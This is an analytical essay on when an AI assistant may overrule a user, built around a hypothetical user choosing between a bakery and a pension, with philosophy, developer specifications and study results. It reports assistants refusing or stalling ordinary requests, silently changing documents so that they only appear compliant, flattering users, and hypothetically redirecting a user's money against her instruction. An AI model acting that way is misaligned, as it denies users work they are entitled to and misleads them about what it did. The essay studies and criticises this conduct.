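Each complaint is one person's, about her own decision, and would be just as strong if she were the only one. The objection therefore doesn't depend on a million complaints adding up to more than 11.75 million points. But scale does change the company's power, because a company that writes one rule for a million people can affect how many bakeries open in a country. Its mistakes also follow a pattern, whereas those of a million separate friends would be scattered. The 50,000 might be mostly first-time business owners whom the rule misjudges in the same way.

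The company could give the power back by letting each user refuse a proposal before the system acted on it. If 600,000 did so, and refused sound and mistaken proposals at the same rate, 570,000 of them would miss a gain of 15 points each and 30,000 would avoid a loss of 50 points each. Total welfare would be 7.05 million points lower than if nobody could refuse. The 600,000 would have kept control of their decisions, and the other 400,000 would have no complaint about control because the system would have acted with their agreement.

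## Exceptions, and weighing a wrong against a benefit

A veto may still be worth having if 570,000 people each lose fifteen points because of it, but it would be much harder to defend if they died. So anyone who thinks the assistant wronged Lena has to say when an override would be acceptable. Sometimes an override breaches no duty to the user, for example because she asked for it in advance. Sometimes it breaches a duty for a reason strong enough to justify the breach, so it wrongs her but is still the right thing to do. Otherwise it wrongs her without justification.

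The correct verdict determines what the provider owes her afterwards. If it wronged her justifiably, it may have something to make up for, even if it would do the same again, whereas it has nothing to make up for if it did no wrong. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly distinguished infringing a right, which can be permissible, from violating it, which means infringing it wrongly.

### When stopping someone does not wrong her

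In *On Liberty*, Mill says that others may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if they know it is unsafe and have no time to warn him. His reason is that liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of an accident, they should warn him and let him cross, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. A new bakery is only a risk, however poor its chances, so Mill would have let the assistant warn Lena and do no more.

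Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, turns the example into a general test of how voluntary a choice is. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and is free from coercion. Misinformation, compulsion, excitement, alcohol and immature reasoning make a choice less voluntary. Someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, thinking it is salt, has not voluntarily chosen to eat poison. Feinberg would let the state stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is.

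Feinberg illustrates this with a patient, Mr. Roe, who asks Dr. Doe for a drug that Doe says will harm him. If Roe replies that it won't, he is mistaken about a medical fact, and refusing him the drug protects him from his own ignorance. If he replies that he wants the harm, his choice is so odd that others may presume something has impaired his judgment, though he may try to convince an impartial panel otherwise. The hardest case for Feinberg is a Roe who says the pleasure will be worth the risk. This Roe may be acting on a considered philosophy of life, and a state that could declare such convictions unsound would have a power it was bound to misuse. But if the drug gave an hour of mild euphoria and then a painful death, others could again presume that his judgment was impaired.

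Lena was like the Roe who had his facts wrong until the assistant told her that the landlord could end the lease. After that, she was like the Roe who accepts the risk. Her choice isn't odd, since calm and well-informed people often open bakeries.

Feinberg lists five factors in judging whether a risk is reasonable: how likely the harm is, how serious it is, how likely the person is to reach her goal, how much the goal is worth to her, and whether she could reach it more safely. An assistant might estimate most of these better than Lena could. But Feinberg calls the worth of the goal "intimately personal", and an assistant's disagreement with Lena about it is not evidence that her choice was involuntary.

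According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg later required a choice to be "voluntary enough", a standard that rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. It makes sense to check a payment of 40,000 euros more carefully than one of 40. But few choices are perfectly voluntary, so a provider could set the standard high enough to pass off almost any override as soft paternalism. As a safeguard, the provider could apply the same standard whichever way the user decided. If ten minutes' thought is enough for Lena to lock 40,000 euros into a pension, it should be enough for an equally large and irreversible investment in a bakery.

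Arneson also doubts that a less than voluntary choice is always foreign to the person who makes it, since deciding impetuously can be part of someone's settled character. In an earlier paper, *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), he counted Feinberg's test among recent attempts to reject or hedge Mill's principle, whereas Feinberg thought even Mill could accept the test.

### Incapacity, emergencies and other people

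Mill made an exception for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think. Feinberg adds that we should leave even these people alone when they are in no danger, so a drunk person may walk home along a safe street. Suppose Lena has a high fever and tells her assistant to order soup and to send 40,000 euros to a stranger who has just phoned her. The assistant should order the soup. It may hold the transfer until she recovers, but it may not put the money into her pension instead.

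The assistant also cannot treat a user's rejection of its advice as proof that she is unable to decide, because it could then justify overruling anyone who disagreed with it. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, forbids treating people as unable to decide just because they make an unwise decision.

An emergency gives the assistant a reason to act without asking, but only until it can ask. If it learns that the landlord is bankrupt while Lena is asleep on a flight, it can hold the payment until she lands. Paying into the pension would go further than the emergency requires, because she could not get the money back when she woke up. Sometimes waiting also makes the decision for her, for instance if the seller will give the premises to someone else overnight. The assistant then has to act on its best evidence of what she would choose. If she told it before boarding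 to pay regardless of what it heard about the landlord, she has already answered, much as Malette had answered Dr. Shulman through her card.

Preventing harm to other people can justify interference that Lena's own good could not. But Mill thought people who lose out to competitors deserve protection only against fraud, treachery and force, so the assistant could not justify stopping Lena merely because her bakery might take another bakery's customers.

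Mill would, however, force people to meet legal duties such as supporting their children. Suppose a court has ordered Lena to pay her brother 12,000 of the 40,000 euros. The assistant could then decline to put that money into the bakery without wronging her, but the brother's claim does not apply to the other 28,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem, in which a legislature passes a law for paternalistic reasons although other sufficient reasons exist. If the assistant would release all the money once engineers removed Lena's welfare from its calculation, the brother's claim is only a pretext.

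### Requests to be overruled

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. They do not wrong him by ignoring his pleas, because they are carrying out his own decision. Lena could likewise tell her assistant to hold any transfer above 10,000 euros for 48 hours, even if she insists on sending it sooner. An assistant that then waits is following her judgment, even if she loses the shop because of the delay.

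Such requests need a limit. Mill held that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the reason for letting him make the sale is his liberty, and the sale would end it. An instruction to "overrule me whenever you think I'm wrong" comes close to such a sale if Lena can never withdraw it, but a 48-hour delay does not.

Many requests fall between these extremes. Suppose that at 50 Lena told the assistant never to let her put her retirement savings into a business, and at 58, calm and well informed, she wants to put them into the bakery. Ulysses expected the Sirens to take away his judgment, but Lena may only have changed her mind, in which case the assistant would be enforcing an old preference against a new one. Her original request would have more authority if it had described the state she feared, such as a gambling relapse, and said how long the restriction should last.

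A provider might also be tempted to treat an old remark as if it were a request. For contracts, Mill recommended what Bentham called "preappointed evidence", formalities such as signatures and witnesses that are completed at the time in case of a later dispute. A dated record of exactly what Lena asked for would serve the same purpose.

### Which Lena has the authority

A personalized assistant faces this difficulty even when its user has made no advance request. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls it the Anchoring Problem. He imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of who she aspires to be. When she disowns a value in those models, the adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to her earlier values, or "chase the horizon" and adopt her latest ones. It will miss genuine changes if it always drops anchor, and go along with every passing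 temptation if it always chases the horizon.

Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian whose host offers her meat. When the adviser reminds her of her ideals, she says they are not hers. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed, or she may be making excuses for a lapse. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but people making excuses say the same things.

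Suppose Lena told her assistant at 55 that security mattered most to her. Her request for the bakery at 58 could have the same explanations. Lang's solution is for the adviser and user to reason together, and the user has more to explain when a change is sudden and large. The adviser may decline to revise its model of the user until she has explained the change, but it may not veto her decision.

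That works as long as the assistant only gives advice. If it also controls Lena's money and pays only for things that fit its model of her values, refusing to revise the model amounts to a veto. The assistant can still doubt that she has really changed, provided its doubts don't delay the payment.

On Feinberg's view, as Arneson explains it, the present self has authority over the later ones. Young people who know that older smokers regret having started may still choose to smoke, and their future regret does not make the choice less voluntary. Similarly, Lena's gratitude at 63 would not give the assistant authority over her decision at 58. Also, nobody can consult Lena at 63 in advance, so giving her future self authority would in practice give it to whoever forecasts what she will want.

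Parfit offered a way to resist this in *Reasons and Persons*. If the psychological connections between a person now and the same person decades later are weak, great imprudence begins to resemble harming somebody else, and others have more reason to prevent it. His argument has some force for a twenty-year-old who starts smoking, but much less for Lena, who at 63 will share most of her memories, plans and friendships with the woman who wanted the bakery.

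### What a justified wrong leaves owing

When no exception applies, a large enough benefit might still justify overruling someone. Arneson argues that a right to autonomy can be genuine without being absolute, because some interferences take very little from people. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates how everyone must live are both paternalistic, but the seat belt law takes far less. If an interference is slight and the good at stake for the person is enormous, he considers it "fanaticism" to insist on the right. Russ Shafer-Landau, who has strong liberal instincts, writes in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that Feinberg's case against legal paternalism once convinced him and that he is now less sure.

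Outweighing a right does not make it disappear. In Feinberg's 1978 example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He is entitled to do this, but most people think he should pay for the damage. We would think worse of him if he left without a note, even if he did nothing else differently.

The comparison is imperfect because the hiker gained at the owner's expense, while a paternalist overrules someone for her own benefit. If Lena has gained overall, there is no net loss to compensate. The provider still owes it to her to say promptly what it did, on what evidence, and that it acted against her instruction. She cannot challenge the override or guard against another if she does not know it happened.

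The provider should also undo what it can. Once the danger has passed, it has no further reason to hold her money. It should cover separate costs too, such as a 2,000-euro deposit she forfeited because of the override, even if she came out far ahead. Otherwise she would be paying for a benefit she had refused.

An apology is more awkward, because people who apologize usually promise not to repeat the act, and a provider that would act the same way again cannot honestly promise that. The provider can still acknowledge that the decision was hers and that it took the decision away from her. The £100 awarded to Ms B served as a similar acknowledgment, although in her case the court found no justification for overruling her.

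A welfarist would judge each of these practices by its effects. Telling Lena the truth usually helps her, but if it would only distress her, the welfarist has no reason to insist on it. This is a reason to doubt welfarism here, because a provider that decided what she could know about the override would be overruling her again.

### A threshold of forty points

Suppose, for illustration, that overriding an important decision is justified only if it raises the user's welfare by at least 40 points. Lena gained only 15 points, so moving her money into the pension wronged her without justification.

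Suppose Lena wants to spend the 40,000 euros on unlicensed injections that would make her feel thirty again for a few months and then almost certainly kill her. She knows this and still thinks it is worth it, and an impartial panel has found her judgment unimpaired. Her welfare would be 5 if the system obeyed her and 75 if it blocked the payment. The gain of 70 justifies blocking it, but the provider still owes her an explanation.

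The number 40 is arbitrary in several ways. No fact about Lena makes a gain of 39 insufficient and a gain of 40 enough. An override with an 80 percent chance of a 60-point gain and a 20 percent chance of a 50-point loss has an expected gain of 38, so it fails. If the chance of success were 82 percent, the expected gain would be 40.2 and the override would pass, but no forecast of a person's life is accurate to two percentage points. A provider could also treat three overrides worth 15 points each as a single policy worth 45, which would pass even though each override would fail separately.

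Someone could avoid the sudden jump by subtracting 40 points from the benefit to account for the wrong. Overriding Lena for a gain of 39 would then be only slightly worse than obeying her. But they would still have to choose a number, and would have no better way to find it.

A single threshold also cannot apply to every decision. If doctors had thought that staying on the ventilator would raise Ms B's welfare by 70 points, the threshold would have justified keeping her on it, but the court held that doing so was unlawful. Anyone who agrees with the court must set a much higher threshold for decisions about one's own body, or deny that any benefit is large enough to justify overruling them. Most people still think that Tom's friends may stop him from killing himself over a lost job. Both cases are about survival, so the size of the benefit cannot explain the difference. It matters more that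 Tom will probably change his mind, whereas Ms B's refusal was settled.

The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope therefore requires more than a large benefit to justify hard paternalism. His seven conditions include strong evidence, a significant harm to prevent, and no morally preferable alternative that restricts autonomy less. The person must also have little autonomy interest in what she wants to do, or a strong interest that is irrational. Lena has a strong interest in how she earns her living, and nothing suggests it is irrational, so the override would fail Pope's conditions even if it gained her more than 40 points.

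The claim that a cutoff exists isn't arbitrary, even if its exact position is. A town can defend having a speed limit without proving that 50 kilometers an hour is better than 49. But the town's drivers can vote on the limit, while a provider that picks its own cutoff is judging whether its own conduct is justified.

### The case for intervening

Conly thinks that liberals overvalue autonomy. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people predictably choose means that defeat their own ends, as when someone who wants a long life smokes, because they discount the future and expect to be luckier than others. She thinks governments should sometimes remove the bad option, for instance by banning cigarettes, because education does not cure these errors and nudges fail many of the people who most need help. She denies that this is disrespectful, since it treats people according to the abilities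 they really have.

Conly accepts such a law only if it prevents something that conflicts with people's own long-term ends, it works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no more efficient measure is available. If Lena wanted the bakery only for steady income at 67 and was too optimistic about its chances, overruling her might well meet the first condition. An opponent can reply that running the bakery is itself Lena's end, so putting her money into a pension does not help her achieve it. Conly's argument is also about public laws, which citizens can debate and repeal. A company's staff share the biases she describes and also have financial interests in the outcome.

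*Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, starts from the observation that people may prefer flattery to truth, and that a system can leave them worse off by giving them what they ask for. A good doctor promotes her patients' health rather than just following their instructions, and clients hire lawyers for their superior judgment. Its contributors hope that future models will learn to resist short-term preferences that conflict with users' stated long-term goals.

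This does not mean that the assistant should have overruled Lena. The paper warns against paternalism and separates "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which others set those goals for them. When it compares AI systems with doctors and lawyers, it leaves the final choice to the client. But it does not settle when a system may, for the sake of a user's longer-term flourishing, constrain, redirect or resist what she says she wants, or what should happen if the system's assessment differs starkly from hers.

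An opponent will say that Lena's case depends on these questions. To "resist" a preference could mean arguing with her or refusing to pay, and only arguing can leave her the final choice. A defender could answer that some users will knowingly pick a system that holds them to their long-term goals. That is a good answer for those users, but it makes the system's authority depend on an advance request, subject to the limits of such requests.

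In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that an assistant that always obeys is a poor teammate. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to cross the road when a car is coming. Mirsky and Peter Stone describe how a machine could do something similar. It would keep a standing goal such as the handler's safety, work out the goal of the immediate command, infer how the handler means to carry it out, and check whether that plan conflicts with either goal. If there is a conflict, the machine would suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

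The guide dog is a persuasive example because the handler wants to reach the other side alive. Like the man on the bridge, he is missing a fact and has no time to learn it. Some of Mirsky's other examples go further. In one, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. If the user is a lawyer who chose the wording deliberately, the software has changed her contract against her wishes.

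Mirsky recommends starting with cases in which people and machines fully share their objectives, the limits of the machine's autonomy are clear, and human designers keep ultimate control. An opponent of overruling can accept all of this and still object in Lena's case, because she and her assistant disagree about the objective. The designers' control also wouldn't give Lena any control. Mirsky also observes that where machines already override people, they do so mainly in navigation, where goals are clear and sensors give reliable, immediate feedback. Surgery, education and mental health are harder because the goals are complex and feedback is sparse or late. Deciding at 58 how to spend one's working life is more like these cases than like navigation.

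The table applies the three objections to six versions of Lena's case, using the invented threshold of 40 points. The loan refusal leaves her own money untouched, so the main objection to it is the one from disrespect, which Shiffrin and Quong develop. Only the objection about control applies to the last case.

| Case | Disrespect | Lost participation | Exclusive control | Welfarism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
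| Lena understands the assistant's reasons and refuses, but it pays into the pension, for a gain of 15 | Unjustified wrong | Unjustified wrong | Unjustified wrong | Right to override |
| The landlord goes bankrupt while she is on a flight, and the assistant holds the payment until she lands | No wrong | No wrong, because she still decides | No wrong if she can lift the hold | Right if holding the payment is likely to help her |
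| The assistant enforces a 48-hour delay that she requested in advance | No wrong | No wrong, because she chose the delay | No wrong if she can cancel the rule for future payments | Right only if the delay is likely to help her |
| The assistant blocks the fatal injections, for a gain of 70 | Justified wrong, so it owes her an account | Justified wrong, so it owes her an account | Blocking this payment is justified, but an unchecked power to do it again is not | Right, and it owes her only what would help her |
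| A bank's assistant refuses her a loan solely for her own good, for a gain of 15 | Unjustified wrong | No wrong, because she still decides about her own money | No wrong if other banks would lend to her | Right to refuse |
| The assistant pays for the bakery, but only because it ranked the bakery first | No wrong, because it acted on no low estimate of her | No wrong, because she decided and her decision took effect | Unjustified wrong, because it could have overruled her | Right to pay |

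## Handling disagreement without deciding alone, and checking that a system does so

Most disagreements between an assistant and its user don't fall under any of these exceptions. The user is competent, nothing is urgent, and the benefit of overruling her is too small to justify it. But she may be missing a fact that would change her mind, so an assistant that silently obeys can fail her too. It needs a way to use what it knows while leaving the decision to her.

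### A procedure for disagreement

An assistant could take six steps:

1. Find out whether the disagreement is about facts or about ends.
2. State the disagreement and the reasons for it once.
3. Offer alternatives that serve the user's own aim.
4. Ask her to confirm any step that she cannot undo.
5. Carry out the instruction in full, or decline openly.
6. Keep a record that she can read, and let her reverse whatever is still reversible.

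Suppose Lena has just told her assistant to pay 40,000 euros for the bakery, but the assistant ranks the pension higher. It starts by asking what she wants from the bakery and what she knows about the premises. Her answers show that she wants to bake for a living even if it pays less, and that she wrongly thinks the lease runs for ten years. The assistant can correct her belief about the lease, but it can only argue with her about baking for a living, because that is a goal.

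An assistant can mishandle a disagreement by focusing on what it thinks is wrong with the user instead of working out what they disagree about. *When History Overrides Intent* collects public reports of this. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had tried to make that day, pointed out that several earlier attempts had also been "final", described the requests as procrastination and refused to help further.

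Next, the assistant tells Lena that the landlord can end the lease after one year and explains why it expects the pension to leave her better off. Repeating this the next morning with nothing new to report would be nagging, though news that the landlord was insolvent would justify a second message. Flattery is the opposite failure. If the assistant calls the bakery an inspired idea while its forecast favors the pension, it withholds something she needs to decide. Developers can cause flattery by accident. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's published specification.

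The alternatives should help Lena do what she is trying to do, rather than repeat the assistant's objection by listing five ways of paying into the pension. The assistant could suggest negotiating a five-year lease, or renting a market stall for six months before she commits all the money.

Before paying, the system asks the user once to confirm, stating the amount, the recipient and that the bank cannot recall the money. An order for 40 euros' worth of flour doesn't need this confirmation, and asking for confirmation endlessly would amount to refusing the user's request.

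If Lena confirms, the assistant pays the full 40,000 euros. If its provider does not allow such payments, it tells her immediately so that she can still pay through her bank. Complying only in part without telling her is worse than either, because she would believe that her instruction had taken effect. For example, the assistant might pay 25,000 euros and keep the rest for her pension, or ask the seller to hold the premises when she told it to accept the offer.

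Finally, the assistant records what Lena asked for, what it objected to, how she answered and what it did. Lena should be able to read this log, because a log that only the provider can read would protect the provider more than her. She should also be able to cancel until the bank sends the money, and the assistant should tell her when that stops being possible. An undo button that changes a setting without returning the payment would not give her an effective way to challenge what happened.

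A welfarist can accept everything up to the confirmation, but not the payment that follows, because it leaves Lena fifteen points worse off. The procedure allows the payment anyway.

### What developers prescribe

Much of this procedure already appears in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Claude is supposed to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a software bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid several of the failures described above, including lecturing people who have not asked for ethical guidance, checking in more than a simple task requires, and giving watered-down help without telling the user why. When Claude declines a request, it should act as a "transparent conscientious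 objector".

Anthropic requires less explanation than the procedure does, because Claude may refuse without giving reasons if it thinks that prudent. If the assistant gave no reasons, Lena would know that she had to pay another way, but not whether it had refused for her own good or to avoid helping an exploitative franchisor. On Shiffrin's account, only a refusal for her own good would be insulting.

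Anthropic also lets businesses that build products on Claude, which it calls operators, restrict what Claude does for users. When an operator's instructions genuinely conflict with a user's, Claude should usually follow the operator's. Suppose a pension company runs Lena's assistant on Claude and forbids it to make transfers to new businesses. Claude should follow that rule but should also be willing to tell Lena that it cannot make the payment, so that she can seek help elsewhere.

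If the company tells it to put her money into the pension secretly, it should not obey. Anthropic's default rules out deceiving users in ways they would object to, and that applies even if the pension serves her interests and the secrecy does her no harm.

Anthropic's guidelines take precedence over instructions from operators and users. Anthropic does not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks. Read broadly, that rule could cover a 40,000-euro payment that no bank can recall. Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and admits that it is difficult to decide how much latitude to give them.

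*Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but that the company does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command, even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case, and gives its commitment to human autonomy and intellectual freedom as the reason. This leaves little room for an assistant to overrule Lena because its own estimate favors the pension.

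However, the user ranks fourth in this chain. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the order OpenAI adopted in September 2025 as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. No one can override a Root rule in a conversation, and a business that builds on the model outranks the person using it. The goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include preventing serious harm to users and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. Either goal could lead OpenAI to write a rule that stops users from doing something that is theirs to decide.

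The principles OpenAI has added for agents that act on a user's behalf closely match the procedure. An agent may act only within a scope the user has agreed to, including subgoals and costs, and it should minimize and disclose irreversible actions. Moving Lena's money into her pension would fall outside any scope she had expressly accepted. But OpenAI also counts implicit agreement, which a provider could stretch to cover almost anything it thought good for her.

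Both companies can rewrite these rules. OpenAI revised its specification again in August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false premises, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. A republican would conclude that users still depend on the companies' will, however good the current rules are.

Models also don't always follow the rules. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When each company's models judged their own answers, Anthropic's models followed its rules about 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. The models and documents are now old, and the judges could be too literal. For example, they marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR because OpenAI's rule called for generic advice. The percentages are only a rough sign that models'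 behavior diverges from their companies' rules. They also cover every kind of rule, so they don't show how often an assistant overrules its users.

### Assistants that hold users to an earlier decision

The most direct evidence about overriding comes from two experiments in *When History Overrides Intent*, a single-author paper. In the first, six models each advised a simulated executive who had removed an employee, Alex, four months earlier. Over ten rounds of conversation, the executive defended the removal, wavered about it or came to regret it, and then asked for a document that contradicted that history. After defending the removal, for example, the executive asked for an email offering Alex the job back. Each model went through each of the three versions 15 times, for 270 requests in total.

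The models delivered 197 of the 270 documents. GPT-5.5 delivered all 45 of its documents, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered only 4. In 38 of its 41 failures, Claude held the document back and asked the executive to explain or reconsider, rather than refusing outright. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's instruction to voice concerns and then respect the user's wishes. Bringing Alex back affects other people too, so a model might have hesitated for reasons unrelated to the executive's good. But five of the models, including Claude, delivered all 130 documents when they received the requests without any earlier conversation, so the earlier conversation was what led models to withhold them.

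Counting deliveries misses silent changes. Of the 197 documents, 71 contained changes that the executive had not requested, most of which softened the message without reversing the decision. In a further test, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out that decision. In 45 replies the system withheld the email, and in 36 the email described the plan to go public as only on hold or delayed. GPT-5.4, which is closely related to the model that had delivered every document about Alex, wrote this kind of altered email in 13 of its 15 runs. An evaluator who checked only whether the founder received an email would have counted those 13 runs as obedient.

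The second experiment examined how people respond. In an invented scenario, 360 participants managed a $10,000 investment and worked with a scripted assistant on a letter recommending it. The lead investor then pulled out, and every participant chose to withdraw from the investment and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant replied in one of six ways.

| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Finally preferred suspension |
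|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
| Reopened the decision without citing the history | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Reopened it by citing the participant's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without mentioning the change | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

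Participants sent a letter that departed from their instruction only when the assistant substituted it without telling them. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 11 reported afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Participants rated the assistant that made the substitution as no more likely to have questioned their decision than the one that obeyed. A provider that only asked users whether its assistant respected their decisions would probably have missed it.

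A defender of overriding can also find support in these figures, because substitution did no worse than obedience when measured by people's final wishes. When the assistant obeyed, 53 of 60 people sent the cancellation, but 26 of the 60 finally preferred suspension, so at least 19 sent a letter that did not match their final preference. With the substituted letter, the number was between 11 and 18.

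But the substituted letter may have produced some of those wishes, since 70 percent of the people who received it preferred suspension, compared with 43 percent of those whose assistant obeyed. The participants were also playing a role in a single scenario, so their decision to cancel may have meant less to them than the bakery meant to Lena. And even those who were content with a suspension in the end had asked to cancel.

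The experiment also shows a drawback of asking. When the assistant asked permission to give its view, the share of participants who sent the letter fell from 88 to 61 percent, although they could still get it by repeating their request. Some of those who didn't send it had changed their minds, which can be a good result of hearing an objection, but others may have given up without changing their minds. The paper recommends pausing to ask only for decisions whose stakes justify it.

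None of the six responses put an objection and the finished cancellation letter in the same message. Doing so would follow the procedure more closely and might avoid much of the downside. Models can refrain from acting on a disagreement and remain able to express it. When the simulated executive asked for their opinion, they gave one based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so every time after delivering what the executive had asked for.

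### A benchmark with six dimensions

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on six kinds of behavior expected to support a user's agency. GPT-4.1 generated 500 user messages for each kind. Another model, o3, scored each reply by starting at 10 and deducting points for listed faults. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| Behavior | What the simulated user does | Average score | What it mainly tests |
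|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 12.8% | Understanding the instruction |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit | 41.6% | Overriding |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 30.7% | Correcting facts |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 38.7% | Ceding judgment |
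| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% | Ceding the work of thinking |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% | Dependence |

The test for value manipulation comes closest to Lena's case. A user might care more about palindromic numbers than about money, and a model loses points if it steers her towards money. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored worst on this test, at 23.3 percent. So a developer's models can do well on most of these measures and still push users towards conventional values. Even this test covers only what a model writes in one reply. None of the tests gives a model control of a user's money and checks whether it follows her instruction.

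In the test for deferring decisions, the simulated user explains why she wants the model to decide, for example because she is under stress, and says she will act on its answer. The models typically expressed hesitation but then recommended a course of action. Scores for OpenAI's models ranged from 48.8 percent for o3 down to 3.5 percent for GPT-4.1 and 2.1 percent for its smaller version.

A low score here does not show that a model wronged anyone. Walker's patient kept his opportunity to decide when he told his daughter to choose his treatment. A model that hands every decision back may itself be ignoring what the user wants. Sturgeon and colleagues justify the deductions by arguing that the decisions are important and the model knows few details about the user. That is a good reason for caution after a single message, but a weaker one for an assistant with years of records about them.

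They also acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question. Anthropic's constitution treats unnecessary questions as a fault, so a model could follow it and still lose points on the benchmark. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that consistently asked clarifying questions. It scored 66.9 percent, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the user's message, such as a word limit.

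To check o3's scoring, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's scores matched the average human rating at 0.58, while the typical person's ratings matched the others' at 0.32. o3's scores were closest to the human ratings for deferring decisions, at 0.72, and furthest for encouraging learning, at 0.29. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are better evidence about which behaviors are hard to train than about how any current assistant behaves.

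### Users who hand over their judgment

*Who's in Charge?*, two of whose four authors work at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude through a privacy-preserving tool. It assessed the risk that users would form distorted beliefs about reality, delegate moral judgments to Claude, or delegate decisions and actions that depend on their values. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risks were concentrated in subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health.

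In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to romantic partners, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending. Users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Claude gave these users the scripts they asked for, so it did not overrule them. The study therefore mainly measures people handing over their judgment. Its definition of disempowerment also includes acting on someone's behalf in ways that do not fit their values, which would cover Lena's pension payment. But transcripts rarely show what happened after a conversation, so most of the figures describe potential disempowerment. An assistant that secretly redirected a payment might leave no trace in the chat.

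In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers could not determine why. Different users may have left feedback, or people may have come to trust the assistant more.

These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train models. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. A company that trained its assistant to win approval could therefore unintentionally teach it to take over users' decisions.

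Another, more innocent explanation for the high ratings is that people may sometimes want to defer. The paper acknowledges this and does not treat deference as disempowering in itself. A user who asks Claude to choose between two restaurants, for example, has given up nothing important. But a thumbs-up records what someone thinks at the time, and people who later regret a message may never return to change their rating.

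### Making human power the objective

Rules and tests are meant to limit how an assistant pursues the goal of helping people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different goal. Their system would try to increase people's power, by which they mean the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, without forming beliefs about which goals anyone actually has.

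For each possible goal *g*, the system estimates C(g), the probability that a person would attain the goal if she pursued it, with a reduction for delay. Her power in bits is then:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all her possible goals. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. If she can attain any one of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k.

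Suppose Lena could put her 40,000 euros into the bakery or her pension, or leave them in her checking account, and her assistant would carry out whichever she chose. Ignoring delay, her power over the money is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the bakery purchase had a 50% chance of going through, the sum would be 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, and her power would fall to log₂ 2.25, or about 1.17 bits. If the assistant locked the money into her pension against her instruction, she would have only one option left, and her power would be log₂ 1, or zero.

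The system would therefore count the override as a loss of power for Lena, however much it raised her welfare. It would also count a goal as attainable only if Lena's own actions could bring it about, given how the system behaves. An assistant that habitually ignored her instructions would reduce her power even before it ignored a particular one.

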